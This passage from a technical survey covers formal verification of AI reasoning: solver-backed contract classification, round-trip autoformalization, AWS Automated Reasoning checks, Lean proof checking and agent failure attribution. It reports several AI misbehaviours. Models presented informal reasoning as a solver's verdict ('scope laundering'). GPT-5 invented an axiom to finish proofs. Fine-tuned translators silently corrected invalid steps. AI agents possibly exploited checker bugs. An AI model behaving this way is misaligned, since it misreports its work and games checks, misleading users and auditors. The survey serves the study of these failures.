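
For the middle column of the table, the researchers prompted the model to classify each example by running the solver on its formulas. They ran Z3 on the same formulas and found that the model had often reported entailment or contradiction when Z3's verdict was neutral. The model had reasoned informally and presented its conclusion as the solver's, which the researchers call scope laundering.

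The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%. The opposite error, where Z3 reached a correct verdict of entailment or contradiction and the model missed it, occurred in only 0.7 to 4.4% of cases.

The instruction may have encouraged this behaviour, since a model that cannot execute code can only imitate a solver run. But a user who reads "the solver confirms that the clause applies" cannot tell that the run was imitated. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because a model that silently fills in a sensible assumption will often agree with the annotators. This may partly explain why the middle column has higher scores than the last.

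Developers can prevent this more easily than most of the failures described so far. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should call the solver, save its output and show that output to the user. An auditor who has the formulas can also rerun them in seconds and compare the verdicts.

### Whether strict logic is the right standard

Some of the strict labels would surprise a lawyer. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The hypothesis that this may include spoken information is labelled neutral because the clause does not state that speech is a form of disclosure, though a court would probably find it obvious that it is. Lawyers also normally understand contractual duties to exclude illegal conduct, even when the contract doesn't mention it, but a solver needs that exclusion written as an explicit formula.

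On this view, the old labels for the 71 examples that moved from entailment to neutral reflect what the contract means to its readers, while the new ones reflect what follows from its words alone. The old labels were therefore not mistakes. A sound solver that answers "neutral" to most sensible questions is not much use to a lawyer. Legal scholars have also warned that turning legal text into code removes room for interpretation that the law depends on.

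The strict standard still helps identify which assumptions an inference needs. *Know Your Limits* proposes having the solver search for the smallest set of extra premises that would change a neutral verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the clause about purposes, the question would be whether the agreement states every purpose for which the parties disclose information. A lawyer can answer that without reading any formulas, and the record then shows who made the assumption. The researchers have not yet tested this.

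Organisations can also settle such questions before the review starts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that converts a company's contract policies into explicit rules. The system reports a violation only if it finds the required facts in the contract and the formal rule confirms the violation. A language model working from the raw policy text was 76.1% accurate, and 84.4% accurate when the researchers added a more precise version of each rule. PolicyGuard scored about 93%, and 97.0% of its decisions were the same in all ten runs. Much of the improvement therefore came from stating the policy more clearly, which would help even without a solver.

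### Translating a rule into logic and back

None of this works if the formulas misstate the rule, and statutes rarely come with correct formulas to compare against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a translation by repeating it:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
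3. In a third call, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

When a rule fails, a language model compares the versions, decides which translation went wrong first and explains the error. The system redoes that translation and any later ones, for up to three rounds.

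The researchers applied this to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The formulas for each code had to share a fixed vocabulary. The table shows the share of rules that passed.

| Code | Model | Before repair | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
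| Transportation | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was bad at finding the faulty step. With an instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first error, it marked the first translation as faulty in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Without that instruction, the rates were 9% and 16%.

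### Errors that survive the round trip

Suppose a rule forbids drivers from passing a streetcar on the left except on one-way streets, and the first formula leaves out the exception. The model then correctly describes this formula in English as a ban on passing streetcars on the left. Translating that description gives the same formula, so comparing the two formulas doesn't reveal the missing exception.

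This can happen with any error in the first formula, because the second and third steps never use the original rule and, if accurate, preserve the error. The check works best on unstable translations, where ambiguous wording or missing vocabulary leads the model to write a different formula each time. It would not catch a misreading that the model makes consistently, such as DeepSeek-R1's in the Olympics problem, if the back-translation kept that reading.

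Failing the check is also weak evidence of a bad formula, since the error may have occurred during the translation back. One of the researchers judged 25 first formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

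A larger comparison used a small language model to flag back-translations that contradicted the original rule or seemed unrelated to it. Across both codes and both models, repair raised the number of passes from 258 to 378 out of 453. The small model flagged 15% of the passing rules both before and after repair, so the additional passes seem about as good as the earlier ones. It flagged 31% of the rules that still failed after repair. Amrollahi and colleagues caution that the small model is unreliable on legal text.

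For each of twenty-six rules, there was at least one model for which no repair method worked. Many of these rules had exceptions, nested conditions or numerical limits that depended on something else, and others needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked. The system also translates each rule separately, so it can miss an exception in another section of the code.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

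Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. AWS announced its general release in August 2025 in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The service splits a policy document into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and rules, mostly of the form "if A, then B". The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

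The customer's experts can then review the result, though the service doesn't require them to. They can read the rules in simple English, which the service generates from fixed templates, or test the policy with questions whose answers they know. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a fidelity report for experts who don't know formal logic. The report links every rule to the statements in the document that support it, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it.

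When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a claim. By default, the service gives a definite verdict only if all three translations are equivalent. A solver then checks the claim against the rules.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on something unstated |
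| Impossible | The premises conflict with the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The three translations disagree |

Two further results cover text that is too complex or that the service can't express with the policy's variables.

An and colleagues illustrate "satisfiable" with a park that charges seniors $35.75 in the low season after a 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. A senior has $35.40, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. But visitors can buy credits for 60 cents that each cover a dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, so the price before tax, including the processing fee, is $38.13. The senior can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.13 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34. The solver found this combination, but two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

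The service also names the rules behind a result. In a test with Ryanair's refund policy, the chatbot answered that a passenger whom the airline had refused to board could get a refund. The result was "impossible", and the service returned two rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, the passenger cannot get a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger can get a refund.

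The rules conflict because the policy states a general rule first and lists its exceptions later, and the translation missed the connection between them. The solver can detect the conflict but cannot determine which rule should take precedence. Some questions were unclear even to people. For example, the policy offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who flew anyway qualify.

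### How often an approval is right

The paper reports a soundness of 99.4%, which is easy to misread because it is based on wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, not of approvals alone. A system that never approved anything would therefore score 100%. In the main test, the service made 1,689 decisions about answers to policy questions, using rules that nobody had reviewed. It rated 179 answers valid, and 10 of those ratings were wrong. Those 10 errors are 0.6% of all decisions, which gives the 99.4%. For someone who has just received an approval, the more relevant figure is the error rate among approvals, 5.6%.

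An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards caution. They chose it because companies running chatbots want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. They also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approves, which was only 14.9%. The service withheld approval in 962 of 1,131 decisions about correct answers. Overall, it withheld approval in 89% of decisions, either rejecting the answer as wrong or declining to judge it.

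| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Service, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 396 | 30 | 7.6% |
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 1.3% |

Requiring three translations to agree cut approvals almost in half but made the remaining approvals only slightly more reliable. The service's approvals were only about two percentage points more reliable than those of language models without a solver. Its main advantage over those models in this test is that each approval comes with rules that someone can check. LINC's approvals were the most reliable, but it failed to produce a verdict in 696 cases, compared with 5 for the service.

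Human review seems to help a lot. After several hours of corrections to the Ryanair rules, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. The evidence is limited because the test had only 62 cases, and the reviewers had used some of them while making corrections. Even with no errors in 20 approvals, the true error rate could be above 10%.

The service's feedback can also help a chatbot revise its answers. With reviewed policies from six businesses, the share of answers rated valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, which the chatbot could fix by adding the missing condition. Feedback helped much less when the translations disagreed, and in those cases revising the policy's variables usually worked better.

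An approval covers only the parts of an answer that the service translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may rate this claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so an auditor needs to read that list as well as the verdict. AWS also advises against using automated reasoning for ambiguous situations or subjective decisions, which rules out many legal questions.

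The service only reports its findings, and the customer's software decides whether to block an answer. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer product that applies automated reasoning to the actions of AI agents and blocks tool calls that violate a company's policies. Tool calls usually have named fields with fixed types, so checking them may require less translation than checking a chatbot's prose, but the company's rules still have to be translated correctly.

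## Proving theorems that a computer checks

Mathematics is easier to formalize than contracts and policies because its terms have exact definitions and a complete proof justifies every step. A proof written for a checker such as Lean is therefore the strongest case of an intermediate state that works as evidence. A machine can check every line, however opaque the network that wrote it.

### How Lean checks a proof

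Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" starts from h, a given proof of "A and B". It splits h into a proof of A and a proof of B, then combines them into a proof of "B and A".

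| Expression | What the kernel works out |
|---|---|
| h | A proof of "A and B" (given) |
| h.right | A proof of B |
| h.left | A proof of A |
| The pair (h.right, h.left) | A proof of "B and A" |

The last line matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the parts were in the other order, the pair would prove "A and B", and the kernel would reject it.

People and AI models rarely write such expressions directly. They write tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on n", and other parts of Lean turn the tactics into an expression. A tactic may contain bugs, and a language model may have picked it for a bad reason, but the kernel still checks the resulting expression. In *Lecture 14*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this combination of a trusted kernel and untrusted proofs a natural fit for AI.

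Every proof also rests on axioms. The command "#print axioms" lists all the axioms beneath a theorem, including those that it inherits from earlier theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- When a construction treats related objects as the same, they become equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.

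If an author skips a step with the placeholder "sorry", the list shows an extra axiom. It would also show an axiom that a model invented to finish a proof, as GPT-5 did with the logic problems.

The list of axioms a theorem rests on can change even when the proof does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that means the same in Lean 4.35.0 and Lean 4.36.0, but rests on two of the three axioms in the older release and all three in the newer one. The difference arises because the newer release fills in a routine step from a different part of its library.

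Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, checks a proof against a statement and a list of permitted axioms, both fixed beforehand, so a model can't pass the check by changing what it has to prove.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can itself have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, and that a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

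In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. Storing proofs so that other programs can recheck them takes a lot of memory, and Paulson knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura thinks the incident supports second checkers because a false proof needed two separate bugs to be accepted, although users have to keep both programs up to date.

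A checker with its own correctness proof is a better answer than either. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under close human supervision and which Lean now includes. Claude also proved that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and compiler bugs remain possible, so the developers also had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language as a cross-check. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

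In November 2026, mathematicians used a tool developed by Breitner to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When writing *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### AlphaGeometry and its traceback

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is an early example of a system that combines a neural network with a symbolic engine to find proofs. It solved olympiad problems in plane geometry, which people first entered in a small formal language. AlphaGeometry uses its own language and engine rather than Lean, so the soundness of its proofs depends on that engine's rules. Chiatti and colleagues nonetheless group it with the systems that use Lean.

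The system works in a loop:

1. The deduction engine applies its geometric rules, and some algebra on angles and lengths, until it finds no new facts.
2. If the goal is among the facts, the system stops.
3. Otherwise, a language model suggests an extra point, such as the midpoint of a side.
4. The engine starts again with the new point included.

Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine has no rule for isosceles triangles, it cannot finish the proof until the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC.

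| | Fact | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB = AC | Given |
| 2 | D is the midpoint of BC | Added by the model |
| 3 | BD = CD | 2 |
| 4 | Triangles ABD and ACD are congruent | 1 and 3, with AD shared |
| 5 | AD is perpendicular to BC | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | The angles at B and C are equal | 2 and 4 |

The engine records where each fact came from, and the traceback follows these records backwards from the conclusion. From fact 6 it reaches 4, then 3, then the starting facts 1 and 2. It never reaches fact 5, which is true but irrelevant, so the proof omits it. Algebraic steps are harder to trace because many combinations of equations can give the same result, so the system solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest set.

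The traceback also produced the training data. The developers generated random figures, had the engine derive everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to its premises. If a proof used a point, such as D, that neither the conclusion nor its necessary premises mentioned, the language model got an example of a useful extra point. The model learned from about 100 million artificial theorems without any human proofs.

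On 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25, about as many as an average gold medallist. For a problem from 2004, the traceback never reached the premise that a certain point was a midpoint, so the theorem holds without it. If the traceback had reached that premise, this would have shown only that this proof used it, since another proof might not need it. Similarly, a clause in one unsatisfiable core of a contract may be missing from another.

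### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes its proofs in Lean and can therefore handle other areas of mathematics. At each point in the search, Lean supplies the known facts and the goals still to prove. A network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. Lean runs each tactic and either reports an error, which ends that branch, or returns the new goals. If a tactic splits a goal in two, as induction does with a base case and an inductive step, the system must prove both. It spends most of its effort on the branches the network rates promising.

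Each proof the system completes becomes training material. A language model produced millions of training problems by translating ordinary mathematical text into Lean. Many of the translations were probably wrong, but this did little harm because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement is still useful for training.

Accurate translation mattered much more at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, for 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had nine hours in total.

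### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the release listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so the withdrawals are not evidence against formal checking. A kernel catches this kind of error because the step that depends on the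 wrong sign no longer follows.

For the other manuscripts, "checked in Lean" establishes only that the formal statement has a proof. A reader could also take it to mean that the formal statement is what the manuscript claims, or that the proof shows how the model found the result, but the checker doesn't test either of these.

Checking that a formal proof compiles can take some work. The Xena Project wants people to compile AI-written code themselves before they rely on it. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the project's blogger ran out of memory trying to compile the code and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. After compilation, it remains to check that the proof uses only the expected axioms and that a second kernel accepts it.

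### Whether the statement is the right one

A formal statement of a theorem can easily be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, but Lean would not accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to write one would discover the mistake.

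A misstated theorem is more dangerous when it is true. If the author had restricted the numbers to positive ones but also assumed that c is smaller than a, then cⁿ would be smaller than aⁿ, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. Only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake.

In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the Xena Project suspects that some formalizations were unfinished on the day of the release.

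A statement is harder to check when it depends on more definitions. OpenAI's result that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 takes nine lines to state and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig. The company Axiom produced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every basic building block of finite symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. These include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, which nobody has carefully checked as far as the Xena Project knows.

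The Xena Project considers the completed proof the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a mistaken definition had left one of the exceptional groups off the list, the theorem would be false and would have no proof. But extra entries on the list would only weaken the theorem, which would still be provable unless the statement separately ruled them out. Mathematicians can test for such entries much as programmers test code, by proving known facts about each definition, for example that the smallest exceptional group has 7,920 elements.

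Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. In mid-November, the Xena Project found that the checks were still incomplete for many of the manuscripts, though it had no reason to expect failures. In a much smaller audit, Artificial Wasteland reviewed the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

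### When the written argument is wrong

Even when a theorem is formalized correctly and its formal proof is valid, the proof in the manuscript may be wrong. An AI system that formalizes a manuscript only has to produce some proof of the theorem that Lean accepts, so it can repair or replace the manuscript's steps. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem is still proved, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

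Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no computer can solve. This worst-case result rules out a method that always translates faithfully, but it doesn't show how often good translators fail on ordinary texts.

*FaithformBench*, published in August 2026, measures how often translators fail on steps known to be right or wrong. The researchers took steps from human-checked mathematical solutions, ranging from school exercises to olympiad problems, and altered each one to make it invalid. The benchmark contains 12,784 steps and their altered counterparts. A translator turns both versions of each step into Lean statements, which an automated prover then tries to prove or refute. A faithful translator should produce a true statement from the original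 and a false one from the altered version.

Three rates go into the overall score:

- E, the share of original steps whose translation the prover refutes
- S, the share of altered steps whose translation it proves (silent correction)
- F, the share of all steps for which the translator produces nothing usable

The score is E/2 + S/2 + F. E and S are halved because each covers only half of the steps. A translator with an E of 4%, an S of 30% and an F of 5% would score 2 + 15 + 5 = 22%.

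The score is a lower bound on how often the translator is unfaithful, because it misses unfaithful translations that the prover fails to settle and those that have the right truth value but the wrong meaning. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score of zero. The bound also depends on the alterations making the steps invalid, which automatic editing can't always ensure.

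The study tested eight translators. All four models fine-tuned for this job often turned invalid steps into provable statements, and those that were better at translating valid steps did so more often. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected steps much less often. This may be because the specialised models were trained on examples in which nearly every statement was true, and so learned to produce provable statements as part of the task.

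The change can be subtle, as in one problem given to Kimina, one of the specialised models. In the problem, x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers had altered a correct value of 45 to 51. Kimina declared x a real number when given the correct version, but a natural number when given the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them, including the wrong one. The false "51" remains in the Lean statement, so a reader who compared only the numbers would see nothing wrong.

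Silent correction defeats the purpose of using Lean to find mistakes in a model's reasoning. It matters much less to someone who has read the final theorem's formal statement and only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

### Formalizing whole theories

Many mistranslations can't be detected from a single statement because the convention it relies on appears elsewhere. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, give an example from a linear algebra textbook that writes F for either the real or the complex numbers. A widely used dataset stated one of the book's theorems for the complex numbers only, and experts later corrected it. The narrower version is true and looks sensible, but a later theorem about real spaces couldn't use it. In a formalized textbook, that gap would affect everything that depends on the theorem.

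To test whether AI models can find such errors, Feng and colleagues built the benchmark FaithAlign from 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, together with the surrounding definitions. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking each phrase to its counterpart in Lean and marking whether the two agree. Of the 4,982 links, 750 are unfaithful, and about a quarter involve context or unstated assumptions. The models had to find the unfaithful links, not just judge the whole statement.

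OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the most errors of the eight models, with an F1 score of 47.8%. It found every error in 34.3% of the faulty statements. Nearly all of these had only one error. When a statement had two or more, it found them all in 4.5% of cases. It failed to link 68.6% of the errors that involved context.

In a second test, the researchers withheld the informal context. For 85 of the 146 statements, this made it impossible to tell whether the translation was faithful. The best model recognised this for only 24 of the 85 (28.2%) and gave a definite verdict on most of the rest. The two tests show that an AI reviewer can't yet replace a person who knows the textbook. Because both had models judge translations, they don't measure how often models make these errors when they write Lean themselves.

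This matters because some enthusiasts now want to formalize all of mathematics as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who include some of the most experienced Lean users, support the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The findings on context lend some support to their warning, since a wrong definition deep in a library affects every statement that uses it, and the kernel won't detect the error.

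### A proof is not a record of its discovery

The isosceles triangle proof introduces the midpoint D without showing how it was found. The language model may have tried a dozen other points first, but the traceback removes them by design. A Lean file likewise contains a working argument without the failed attempts or the source of the idea. Often someone wrote the file only after the result was known, by formalizing a finished manuscript.

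A log of AlphaProof's search would also show which tactics the system tried and which branches it abandoned, but not why the network favoured one lemma over another.

OpenAI published very little about how its model found the October results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning and gives the average computation per result as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten results, and they object to calling the compressed summaries "reasoning traces". With an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), OpenAI published "reasoning walkthroughs" in a separate document from the proofs.

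According to OpenAI's own statistics, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Anyone deciding how far to trust the model on the next problem needs that figure, but it can't be learned from the proofs in the October release. The proofs also don't show whether the model adapted an idea from an existing paper, which matters for giving credit. An investigator would need the full record of the search to find out, because a summary written afterwards can leave out the borrowed step, just as a chain of thought can leave out a hint.

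## Finding out why an agent failed

Engineers who test a robot or a self-driving car in simulation usually have a full record of each test, because the simulator stores every position and speed. They can also run the same test again with one thing changed. Automated tools can find hundreds of scenarios in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) crashes or doesn't finish its task, but they don't explain why it failed.

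*NeSy-CSA* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuro-symbolic system that looks for the reason an agent failed. Its intermediate state consists of measurements from the failed run and the results of small subtasks, and is used only to attribute the failure to a cause.

### From possible causes to a conclusion

The system starts with a few thousand simulated runs from one environment, each with a label for failure or success. It then explains a failed run as follows:

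1. A language model proposes factors that might explain failures, such as the distance between two agents, and writes code that computes each factor from a run's data.
2. The system removes near-duplicates, and statistical tests keep only the factors whose values differ clearly between failures and successes.
3. A language model divides the question of why a run failed into subtasks and arranges them in a graph, so that later subtasks can use the results of earlier ones.
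4. The system works through the graph. If code can carry out a subtask and the result is checkable, a language model writes a program for it from basic functions, such as measuring a distance or comparing two times. Otherwise, a language model answers in words, using the run's data and the earlier results that the subtask depends on.
5. The result of the last subtask is the explanation.

A factor passes the statistical tests if it differs significantly between failures and successes, after a correction for testing many factors at once, and if the difference is more than half a standard deviation. Significance alone would be too lenient because the navigation data contain 211 failures and 1,789 successes, enough for a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations to count as significant before the correction. The tests reduce 10 to 13 candidates to two or three, but they can't separate causes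 from effects. For example, a car's final speed will differ between crashes and successes because crashes stop cars.

Ordinary code checks that the graph's steps are in order, that each one depends only on earlier steps, and that each result has the format the next step requires. If the graph fails, the language model generates another. A graph with irrelevant questions in a valid order would pass. The system builds one graph per environment and reuses it for every failure, which cut token use at this stage from about 1.27 million to 5,500 without making the explanations worse.

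Code computes the factors from exact coordinates, so their meanings are clearer than those of the concepts in a driving log, where "red light" might stand for a pedestrian. But a language model wrote that code, so a factor named "approach rate" means whatever the code computes, which may not match the name.

### An agent that stopped 0.02 short

In the navigation environment, several agents must each reach a landmark without colliding too often. Chu and colleagues trace one failure in which Agent 2 ends 0.22 from Landmark 3, outside the limit of 0.2. The collision checks and most other factors matter little. The system attributes the failure to Agent 2 making too little progress, and also reports that the agents' speeds were closely synchronised.

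Language models without this machinery gave worse explanations of the same run. One blamed collisions, although nothing in the trajectory supported this. Another, which reasoned step by step, claimed that Agent 1 had started too far away and never arrived, but it did arrive. Anyone with the trajectory can check both claims, and a system that computes the distances before drawing a conclusion is much less likely to make such mistakes.

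Still, "0.22 is more than 0.2" hardly explains the failure. Failing to reach a landmark is one way a run can fail in this environment, so the comparison only restates the failure in numbers. An engineer would want to know why Agent 2 stopped short. The synchronised speeds suggest that it may have slowed down because the others did, but the case study doesn't test this.

### Changing the scenario and running it again

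The final distance is an outcome, so it can't be set before a run. To test an explanation, Chu and colleagues instead extract the scenario parameters mentioned in it, such as a starting position or a speed. They shift each one in the suggested direction by at most 30% of its permitted range, leave all other parameters alone, and rerun the simulation. If the run no longer fails, they count it as a rescue. This resembles correcting a concept by hand, but it changes the simulated world rather than a model's description of it.

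They used 200 failures per environment and ran each experiment three times. The table shows the share of failures rescued.

| Environment | Language model alone | With tools | With step-by-step reasoning | NeSy-CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 71.3% | 62.7% | 59.8% | 99.5% |
| Navigation by several agents | 59.3% | 51.8% | 44.0% | 69.3% |
| Walking on two legs | 79.5% | 80.2% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
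| City driving | 47.5% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 61.0% |
| Average | 64.4% | 61.2% | 57.1% | 79.2% |

NeSy-CSA beats the best alternative by 28 points for aircraft but by only 7 to 10 points elsewhere. Relative positions and headings largely determine whether two aircraft get too close, so a few well-chosen changes can prevent nearly every failure. In city driving, some scenarios are so constrained that no small change helps.

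The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. When they replaced symbolic execution with a language model that handled every subtask in words, the average fell from 79.2% to 64.6%. That is about what the language model scored alone, even though the system still had its selected factors and its graph. The average fell to 69.2% without the graph and to 70.2% without the selection of factors.

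The computed results seem to matter most, but giving a language model tools is not enough to get the benefit. The model with tools, which could make single calls to a fixed set of functions, did worse than the model alone in two environments. NeSy-CSA writes new programs when a subtask needs them and passes their results to later steps.

### What a rescue supports

A rescue shows that changing the named parameters was enough to prevent a failure in the simulator. Chu and colleagues go further and treat higher rescue rates as evidence of more accurate attribution. This is partly justified, since the other methods rescued fewer runs in the same test. But the paper reports no control in which the researchers changed unnamed parameters by the same amount to see how many runs that would rescue.

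The control matters because failures are rare in these datasets. Only 201 of the 6,000 aircraft scenarios are failures, so replacing a failed scenario with a random one from the dataset would "rescue" it 96.7% of the time. The same calculation gives 89.5% for navigation, 88.2% for walking and 93.3% for driving, and NeSy-CSA's rescue rate is higher only for aircraft. The comparison is crude, because a random replacement changes everything at once, whereas NeSy-CSA changes a few parameters within limits. But it shows that a rescue rate of 87% or even 99.5% is weak evidence by itself. The measure also doesn't penalize naming many parameters, although naming more gives a method more chances to change something that helps.

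The changes can also be large. If positions run from −1 to 1, 30% of the range is 0.6, thirty times the distance by which Agent 2 missed its limit. Starting the agent that much closer to the landmark might make the run succeed regardless of what caused the original failure.

A control would not settle which cause was the actual one. Suppose two aircraft come too close because one approaches fast and the other turns late. Either slowing the first or turning the second earlier would prevent the failure, so showing that one change works doesn't rule out the other cause. And if either of two faults is enough to make a run fail, correcting only one won't prevent the failure, just as deleting one contract clause changes nothing when another clause forbids the same thing.

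The test also changes only the scenario, while the fault may lie in the agent. If the agent's neural network reacts too slowly, reducing the other aircraft's speed will prevent the failure, and the report will list speed as the cause. That result is useful to someone designing further tests but could mislead someone trying to repair the agent.

A second evaluation compares the system's graph with procedures that three researchers wrote in advance. A program measures how similar the descriptions of the steps are and keeps the score for the closest of the three procedures. The average F1 score was 87%, with 100% for aircraft. This is evidence that the system chooses sensible steps, but it doesn't show that the code for those steps works. A step described as "check for collisions" gets the same score whether or not its code detects collisions. The system also uses one graph for a whole environment,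 so the score doesn't measure whether its explanations of individual failures are correct.

### Which agent, and which step?

Agents built on language models search the web, edit code and handle customer requests, often in teams whose members have different roles. Their logs are mostly text. When a team fails, a developer wants to know which agent was responsible and at which step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark for diagnosing failures, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, they use the earliest. Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have achieved. This took them 84 hours in total,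 and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their annotations.

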